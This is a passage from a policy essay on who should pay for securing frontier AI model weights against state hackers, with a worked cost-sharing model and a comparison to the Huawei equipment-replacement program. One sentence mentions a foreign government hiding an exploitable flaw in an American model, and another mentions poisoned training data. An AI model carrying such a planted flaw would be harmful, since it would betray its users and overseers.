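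In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a framework of cyber and physical security practices for AI and apply it to contractors. The government would act as a customer, as it does with the rules on unclassified defense data. A lab could try to recover the cost through its contract prices, but it would recover little if it earned little from the Pentagon. It could also turn the work down if it found the terms too expensive.

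Mills reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary framework for labs to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. According to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon Launchpad, the Treasury is helping to run a system through which labs can share models before release. It is also helping to develop a classified test of the models' hacking abilities.

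The order also put the Treasury in charge of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which will work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to find software flaws and decide which to fix first. Labs might benefit if the clearinghouse finds flaws in software they use, but they may give more help than they get, because their models are good at finding flaws in other organizations' software.

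In October, Conner (2026) noted in the legal publication Lawfare that the administration had not published its framework, and that even the list of models it covered was unclear. The public therefore could not check whether the administration had asked labs to secure their weights under the framework or offered them anything in return.

Much of the government's testing measures what a model can do rather than whether a spy could steal it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described how the Energy Department's nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Such a test doesn't protect the model, but it helps the government decide how much protection the model needs.

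Labs can get some help that is not specific to AI. A lab with a Pentagon contract should qualify for the NSA's free services for defense contractors, such as a list of malicious internet addresses to block. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has held exercises where AI companies and officials practiced responding to an attack. These services cost labs little, but they fall far short of the protection Level 5 requires.

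### Who would pay under each proposal

Most published proposals describe what the government should do in more detail than who should pay. Nevo's would have taxpayers pay the most. He wants the Pentagon or the Energy Department to start with small secure sites that can run models but not train them, then lead the construction of full-scale Level 5 data centers, which the government would own and companies would help run, much as contractors run the national laboratories.

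Nevo wants other agencies to supply research and services. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove that it works as intended. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would stage attacks on important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and stolen employee credentials. These would be much tougher than the NRC's mock attacks, which stay within the design basis threat. Nevo also wants federal help vetting staff, and cites the NRC's rules as a precedent for the legal changes this might need.

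Nevo's proposal does not set a rent for labs that use the government's data centers. Taxpayers would cover only the extra cost of Level 5 security if labs paid what an ordinary data center would charge, but they would also pay for the labs' computing power if labs used the centers free for commercial work.

RAND's Mitch, Malone and colleagues set out four approaches with a smaller direct role for taxpayers. They compared how much security each would achieve and how heavily it would burden the industry, but their comparison did not include dollar figures. The last column of this table is an inference from how similar programs work.

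| Approach | Security achieved | Burden on industry | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Labs for protection; taxpayers or industry fees for inspectors |
| Approval for federal use | Medium | Medium | Labs at first, then federal customers through prices |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Low | Labs, including the auditors' fees |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Labs for what they choose to buy; taxpayers for intelligence and testing |

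Only the enforced standards would explicitly aim to protect labs against states. They would apply to every developer of high-risk models, so no lab could save money by doing less than its rivals. They are the closest of the four to nuclear regulation and would bring the same dispute over how strong an attacker a private company should have to stop. Approval for federal use resembles the contractor rules. A lab could avoid the cost by giving up its government customers, which limits how strict the government can be.

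CSET calls for a "coordinated multi-agency effort" to make the highest levels of security achievable for labs. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would first explore the options. CSET describes the measures it proposes as relatively cheap. Agencies would share intelligence and what they have learned from running secure sites, while DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies would pay for research on protecting models that many customers use. Taxpayers would fund that work, but labs would still have to buy and install most of the defenses.

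The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also wants federal research on AI security, with AI companies sharing computing power and access to their models. The SL5 Task Force plans to propose research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA. Public research makes the most sense for problems that every lab shares, such as detecting poisoned data, because a single lab would have little reason to pay for research that also helped its competitors.

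Two other proposals would give the government more authority over labs. ARI (2026), a report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and that Congress let the executive branch set minimum security standards, which labs would presumably pay to meet. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes sorting models by danger, as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities, and putting independent examiners inside the companies. It models the examiners on federal supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. Banks and reactor owners pay for most of that supervision through fees, so if the government copied those systems in full, labs would pay for their examiners too.

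Few authors call directly for financial support. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that the US government give labs technical help and other support, "including financial", but doesn't specify an amount. Thiergart suggested funding in her talk, along with cheaper electricity and exemptions from building regulations for labs that reach a certain security level.

Cheaper electricity would reward a lab for better security without adding to the federal budget, but if a utility sold the lab power below cost, its other customers or its shareholders would pay the difference. They might live far from the lab and gain no more from its security than anyone else. The discount would also depend on how much power the lab used rather than how much it had spent on security.

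Lack of money is a weak argument for subsidizing the largest labs. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and argues that labs and their wealthy backers should put some of their own money into security research. A stronger argument for public money is that much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the labs. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that hides a flaw in an American model so that it can exploit the flaw in a war. The flaw would not affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to pay to keep it out.

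## One AI security bill under each payment rule

How much security public money buys depends on the payment rule, as a hypothetical lab with invented figures can show.

Suppose that a state attacker copies the lab's weights. The lab loses $10 billion, mostly because its competitors catch up, and other people lose $40 billion. If the lab spends x billion dollars on security, the probability of theft is

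p(x) = 0.5 × e^(-x/0.5)

With no security, the risk is 50 percent. Each $350 million or so spent on security halves it, so early spending cuts the risk much more than later spending.

### How much the lab and the country would want to spend

The lab wants to minimize x + 10p(x), the sum of its spending and its expected loss. One more dollar of security reduces its expected loss by 10e^(-2x) dollars. The lab keeps spending until that saving falls to one dollar, which happens when e^(-2x) = 1/10. Solving for x gives (ln 10)/2, so the lab spends about $1.15 billion, and the risk of theft is 5 percent.

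The country as a whole would lose $50 billion, so when security spending is x billion dollars, one more dollar reduces the country's expected loss by 50e^(-2x) dollars. The best level of spending for the country is where that reduction equals one dollar, at x = ln(50)/2, or about $1.96 billion. This cuts the risk to 1 percent.

Suppose the government repays a share s of the lab's security spending. Each extra dollar then costs the lab only 1 - s dollars, so the lab keeps spending until 10e^(-2x) = 1 - s. At the spending level that is best for the country, e^(-2x) is 1/50, so the left side is 10/50, or 0.2. The government should therefore repay 80 percent, which is the fraction of the harm that falls on other people (40/50).

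The 80 percent figure does not depend on the shape of the curve. If a lab pays a fifth of the cost and bears a fifth of the harm, its bill is always a fifth of the country's, so the cheapest choice for the country is also the cheapest for the lab. This is true even of an isolated network that gives no protection until it is complete. The result assumes that the lab cares only about expected dollars and that every dollar the government repays went into real security.

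### Five payment rules

The table applies five payment rules to this lab. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| Rule | Total spending | Risk of theft | Lab pays | Government pays | Others' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from defending against states | $1.15 | 5% | $1.15 | $0 | $2.00 |
| Unfunded mandate | $1.96 | 1% | $1.96 | $0 | $0.40 |
| Overhead reimbursement, government at 2% of the cost base | $1.16 | 4.9% | $1.14 | $0.02 | $1.96 |
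| Flat 80% repayment | $1.96 | 1% | $0.39 | $1.56 | $0.40 |
| 80% repayment above the first $1.15 billion | $1.96 | 1% | $1.31 | $0.64 | $0.40 |

Under the exemption, the lab still spends $1.15 billion on security to protect its own business. But security spending and expected losses together cost the country $3.65 billion, about $1.2 billion more than at the best level of spending.

The unfunded mandate reaches the best level of security spending without any public money. The lab spends an extra $0.80 billion to cut its own expected loss by $0.40 billion, so it is about $0.4 billion worse off and has reason to fight the order. The regulator also has to either know that $1.96 billion is the right amount or write a standard that costs about that much to meet, and then check that the lab has complied.

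Overhead reimbursement, the rule for defense contractors, has little effect on the lab's total spending. The government pays $23 million, but the lab's total rises by only $10 million because the other $13 million replaces money the lab would have spent anyway.

### Paying for security the lab would have bought anyway

The two 80 percent repayments produce the same security, but the flat one costs taxpayers $0.92 billion more. Without help, the lab would have spent $1.15 billion. With the flat repayment it spends only $0.39 billion, so $0.76 billion of the government's $1.56 billion replaces money the lab would have spent anyway. Other people's expected loss falls by $1.60 billion, so the public's net gain is only $0.04 billion.

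Repaying the lab only for spending above $1.15 billion avoids most of this waste. The lab pays the full cost of everything it would have bought by itself, then 20 cents of each further dollar. It has the same incentive to spend up to $1.96 billion, because its share of the last dollar is unchanged.

The starting point is hard to find because only the lab knows what it would spend unaided. The lab also gains 80 cents for every dollar by which it understates that amount. If it persuaded the government that it would have spent only $0.5 billion, the repayment would rise from $0.64 billion to $1.16 billion, with no improvement in security.

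The government could use the lab's audited spending from before anyone proposed the program as the baseline. But frontier labs grow so fast that last year's spending may be far below what they would spend next year anyway. A lab that expected such a program could also postpone purchases to lower its baseline.

Setting the starting point too high costs taxpayers less, up to a limit. In this example, the lab would still accept a starting point of up to about $1.45 billion, and at that level the government would pay only about $0.4 billion. Above that, the lab would do better to ignore the program and go back to spending $1.15 billion. The government would then pay nothing, but the risk of theft would return to 5 percent.

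### The government's real share of a lab's business

The table's 2 percent is probably too high for the leading labs. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Kitson 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*) and another $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about $33 billion in nine months. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion.

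The best figure for Anthropic's government sales comes from its lawsuit against the Pentagon. In March 2026, the company told a federal court that it had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. More than $150 million of annual revenue depended on existing and expected Defense Department contracts.

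Half a billion dollars is 1.1 percent of Anthropic's average annualized revenue over the nine months and 0.7 percent of its annualized third-quarter revenue. The Pentagon's part is 0.2 to 0.3 percent. These shares may be too high, because the forecast assumed that the government would remain a customer. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The public-sector figure may also include customers other than the federal government.

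The available figures give only an upper limit on the Pentagon's share of OpenAI's revenue. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in October 2026 (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). If the Pentagon paid OpenAI the full $200 million in a single year, that would be 0.4 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

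The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts the whole sale when a customer buys through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's revenue would be about $70 billion and the Pentagon's share would be 0.3 percent.

OpenAI also sells to civilian agencies. In September 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, agreed to 27 months of discounted ChatGPT access (Jamison 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). Agencies pay for what they use, so the deal's size is uncertain. Civilian agencies would have to spend $800 million a year, on top of the Pentagon's $200 million, to bring the government's share to 2 percent.

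Revenue is only a stand-in here, because contractors allocate overhead by cost. The government's small share of revenue also overstates what it would repay. Under a discounted price per use, the lab doesn't bill the government for its actual security costs and can recover them only if the price is high enough.

Putting these shares into the example makes the reimbursement even smaller.

| Government's share | Government pays | Increase in total security spending |
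|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $5 million | $2 million |
| 1% | $12 million | $5 million |
| 2% | $23 million | $10 million |
| 7.4% | $87 million | $38 million |

The last row allows for growth in Anthropic's public-sector business, which the company had projected would reach several billion dollars within five years. If that business reached $5 billion while total revenue stayed at $68 billion, its share would be 7.4 percent, and the risk of theft would still be 4.6 percent. To get the full 80 percent through overhead, a lab would have to do four-fifths of its business with the government on contracts that repay its costs.

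### Changing the loss figures

The $40 billion loss to other people is the least certain number in the example. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, criticizes a well-known book on cyberwar for mentioning market failure in passing without explaining it. Calling the harm to others "large" has the same weakness, so the conclusions need to hold for other figures. The next table keeps the same curve and changes only the losses, with all dollar amounts in billions.

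| Loss to lab / others | Best repayment share | Risk: unaided / best | Government pays, flat | Government pays, above unaided spending | Fall in others' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $40 | 80% | 5% / 1% | $1.56 | $0.64 | $1.60 |
| $10 / $10 | 50% | 5% / 2.5% | $0.75 | $0.17 | $0.25 |
| $10 / $190 | 95% | 5% / 0.25% | $2.52 | $1.42 | $9.03 |
| $30 / $20 | 40% | 1.7% / 1% | $0.78 | $0.10 | $0.13 |
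| $2 / $48 | 96% | 25% / 1% | $1.88 | $1.55 | $11.52 |

The right share varies from 40 to 96 percent, so 80 percent is not a recommendation. The case for flat repayment is also fragile, because taxpayers pay several times what other people gain when the lab bears half or more of the harm.

In every row, repaying only the lab's additional spending costs the government less than other people gain. This is true for any smooth curve on which each extra dollar buys less security than the one before, as long as the government knows the losses and what the lab would spend without aid.

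Setting the government's share somewhat too low or too high does limited damage. Suppose the true losses are $10 billion and $40 billion, but the government repays only 50 percent of the additional spending. The risk falls to 2.5 percent, and the country gets about three-quarters of the possible benefit. If the government repays 95 percent, the lab overspends, but the country still gets nearly three-quarters of the possible benefit.

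The cost of defense matters more. If security were ten times as expensive, so that halving the risk took $3.5 billion instead of $350 million, the lab in the original example would spend nothing on it, and the risk would stay at 50 percent. The country would want $8 billion of spending, which would cut the risk to 10 percent, and the best repayment share would still be 80 percent. Security Level 5 may be closer to this case, where a lab may find that a partial defense is affordable but useless against a top state attacker.

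Research on cybersecurity spending gives a rough upper limit on what a lab would spend. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, explain that for two broad families of risk curves, an organization should spend no more than about 37 percent of the loss it would expect without the investment. Other researchers have found curves that break this rule, but the curve used here belongs to one of the two families. With no security, the lab's expected loss is half of $10 billion, or $5 billion, so it would spend at most about $1.8 billion, whatever the defense costs.

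The country's expected loss is $25 billion, so its limit is $9.2 billion. If Level 5 added $3 billion to the cost of a data center, the lab would refuse to pay for it, though it might be worth the price to the country. If it added $10 billion, it would not be worth the price to either unless a theft would do more harm than the example assumes.

The example also treats security as a single purchase. In *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021), the result depends partly on how fast security assets lose value. A shielded building may last 20 years, but a lab must pay its security staff every month and keep fixing new software flaws. A one-time grant would suit the building much better than the staff.

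### Where AI labs differ from reactors and contractors

The Air Force can shoot down a bomber before it reaches a reactor, without entering the plant or knowing how it works. Defending a lab against hackers requires work inside the lab's own network: controlling who can open each file, watching for unusual traffic and checking the programs that run near the weights. The government can provide warnings and other help from outside, but these cover only part of the job.

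Britain's nuclear police can guard a reactor without reading the operator's email, but government defenders working inside a lab's network might see customers' data and unreleased research, and could slow down the lab's engineers. The lab will therefore probably have to do most of the defense itself, and the government's main choice is whether to order that work, pay for it, or do both.

The timing of attacks also weakens the comparison with the enemy-of-the-state rule. The Atomic Energy Commission expected the armed forces to deal with an enemy's attack on a reactor, and nobody expected such an attack in peacetime. State hackers break into companies' networks even in peacetime, and they may keep trying for years. A lab needs defense every day, so it can't wait for a national emergency to bring in public protection, and an emergency budget is a poor way to fund its security.

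AI labs also differ from reactors in that nobody can recover stolen weights. At a reactor, guards can delay attackers, and police who arrive an hour later may still prevent a release of radiation. Once a copy of a model has left the country, a response force can do nothing about it. The lab may not even know about the theft, because it still has the original. Insurance could repay the lab's owners, but the thief would still have the model. Spending before an attack is therefore worth more, relative to spending afterwards, at a lab than at a reactor.

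If a better model becomes freely available a year after a theft, the stolen copy no longer gives the thief much advantage. This is a reason to protect a lab's newest models most heavily and to stop paying to protect old ones. But the better model's release doesn't help if the thief has already used the stolen one to develop a weapon or train a successor.

A defense contractor can often separate its government work from its other work, but a lab that sells the same model to the Navy and to private customers has to protect every copy of the weights, because a thief needs only one. A secure government site would protect the weights only if the lab kept them nowhere else or secured every other site equally well.

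Overhead reimbursement covers little of the cost because most of a lab's customers are private. But a lab could recover the cost from those customers, as a regulated utility does. The extra $0.80 billion under the mandate is 1.2 percent of $68 billion in annual revenue. If every lab had to spend the same share of its revenue, each could raise its prices by about that much without losing customers to the others. That would remove most of the disadvantage that Nevo expects for a lab that invests heavily in security when others don't. Foreign developers outside the mandate would still have a small price advantage.

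### Paying carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment

The US government has sometimes repaid firms that were not its contractors for defending the country against a foreign state. In the clearest recent case, telephone and internet carriers were using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE that the government considered a national security risk. A law signed in March 2020 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, to repay them the reasonable cost of removing, replacing and disposing of that equipment.

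Congress limited the program to carriers with ten million or fewer customers, which excluded the largest carriers. Those with two million or fewer had priority for funding. Reimbursement did not depend on how much the government bought from a carrier, so a rural telephone company with no federal contracts could recover its full cost.

The main problem was that Congress provided $1.9 billion, while the FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). At first, carriers could get only about 39.5 percent of their approved costs, according to RBR's *FCC Repays Big Treasury Loan Following Auction Success*. The missing $3.08 billion arrived only in 2025, after Congress let the FCC borrow it from the Treasury. Small carriers then became eligible for their full approved costs. Level 3 Communications,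 which was not in the priority group, got the leftover funds, covering less than 30 percent of its estimate.

The FCC has repaid the loan partly with money from a June 2026 sale of radio frequencies, which brought in $3.57 billion in winning bids. The carriers that bought the frequencies provided the cash, but taxpayers bore the cost because the government could have spent the proceeds of a public asset on something else.

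The work has also taken much longer than planned. Most carriers had a deadline of May 8, 2026, but by mid-June carriers had certified the work as complete for only 53 of the 126 priority applications, or 42 percent. The FCC gave extra time to 26 participants in May and four more in June (Neenan 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). By the end of May, more than six years after the law passed, the agency had approved about $1.5 billion in claims, less than a third of the original estimate.

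Lack of money was one of several causes. In the latest updates, about 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting new equipment, 15 percent had labor shortages, 15 percent cited the weather, and 11 percent had trouble with permits or access to sites. A lab that needed special chips and a shielded building could have trouble getting equipment and workers even with full funding.

The FCC controlled the spending fairly well. It published a catalog of expected prices, and its reviewers compared invoices with it and checked whether new equipment did more than the old. A carrier that breaks the rules and fails to correct the problem must return all the money. The agency classified less than 0.1 percent of payments as improper. It also proposed a $14,000 fine for a company that had refused to let inspectors in.

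AI security would be harder to control this way. An inspector can count the Huawei antennas on a tower and see when they are gone. Carriers were also unlikely to throw out working equipment without being paid, whereas labs already buy a lot of security, so repaying labs would displace more private spending than the Huawei program did. There is also no catalog of normal prices for keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

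The funding shortfall is the more worrying precedent. Suppose Congress promised to cover 80 percent of the hypothetical lab's additional spending but provided enough for only 39.5 percent, and the lab planned for the smaller share. It would spend $1.40 billion instead of $1.96 billion, and the risk of theft would be 3 percent instead of 1 percent. If the defense worked only when complete, the lab might not start building it.

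### Objections to paying the labs

The labs' wealth is the most obvious objection. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. The $1.96 billion security bill would be 1.5 percent of that cash. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so the money is not idle, but the company could clearly pay for much more security if it chose to.

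A subsidy is meant to change what the lab buys, regardless of what it can afford, but a mandate would do that too without giving the lab's shareholders anything. The labs' wealth is a good argument for a mandate wherever the government can write a workable standard and inspect the result. Where it can't, paying for part of the additional spending may be more practical.

Public money for labs would also compete with other uses. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) calls for Congress to put $500 million into matching credits, but for using AI to find flaws in critical systems rather than for securing the labs. A similar credit that matched the hypothetical lab's own additional spending dollar for dollar would cost $173 million and cut the risk of theft from 5 to 2.5 percent.

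A more serious worry is what the government would ask for in return. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. A government that paid for a lab's security could threaten to stop paying after a similar dispute.

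Turning down the subsidy would not prevent government intervention, because the government can intervene without one. Anthropic's stock market prospectus warns investors that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a cloud computing analyst who thought another standoff between the company and the administration would have a "chilling effect" on research and expected more such disputes.

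Still, a subsidy would give officials something new to withhold. The $0.64 billion repayment in the example is about four times the annual revenue that Anthropic expected to lose from the Defense Department, and the flat repayment is about ten times that revenue. Congress could reduce the danger by fixing the formula in law, letting labs appeal to a court, and putting an agency that doesn't buy AI for the military in charge of the payments. Some danger would remain, because a later Congress could always cut the funding.

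Smaller developers might object that public money would favor the leading companies, and a badly designed repayment could do that. Suppose a new lab would lose only $2 billion from a theft, but the theft would do the same $40 billion of harm to others. Without aid, the lab would spend $0.35 billion on security and face a 25 percent risk of theft. If the government repaid only spending above $1.15 billion, the larger lab's starting point, the new lab would ignore the offer. Attackers could then steal its model instead.

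An unfunded mandate would be even harder on the new lab, which would have to pay the same $1.96 billion as its larger rival. A separate starting point for each lab would help. The repayment formula would also repay a higher share of the smaller company's costs, because other people would bear 95 percent of the harm from a theft of its model. The telecom program put small carriers first, but it had the advantage that smaller networks generally needed less work. A small lab's weights may be as dangerous as a large lab's and may need almost the same protection.

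Finally, a lab that is exempt from any duty to stop foreign states may be tempted to blame every theft on one, and outsiders will often be unable to check. If the exemption also protected the lab from lawsuits, it would weaken the lab's reason to spend on security. Suppose it cut the lab's loss in a theft from $10 billion to $8 billion. The lab would spend $1.04 billion instead of $1.15 billion, and the risk of theft would rise from 5 percent to more than 6 percent.

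As a partial remedy, the nuclear rules suggest defining the lab's duty by the strength of the attack instead of the attacker's nationality. A lab that lost its weights through a stolen password would then be responsible even if the thief worked for a foreign government. Congress could also make any exemption expire unless an agency had agreed to provide the missing defense and had the money to do it. The lab would still have to keep records good enough to show how the thief got in, which a lab with weak security may not have.
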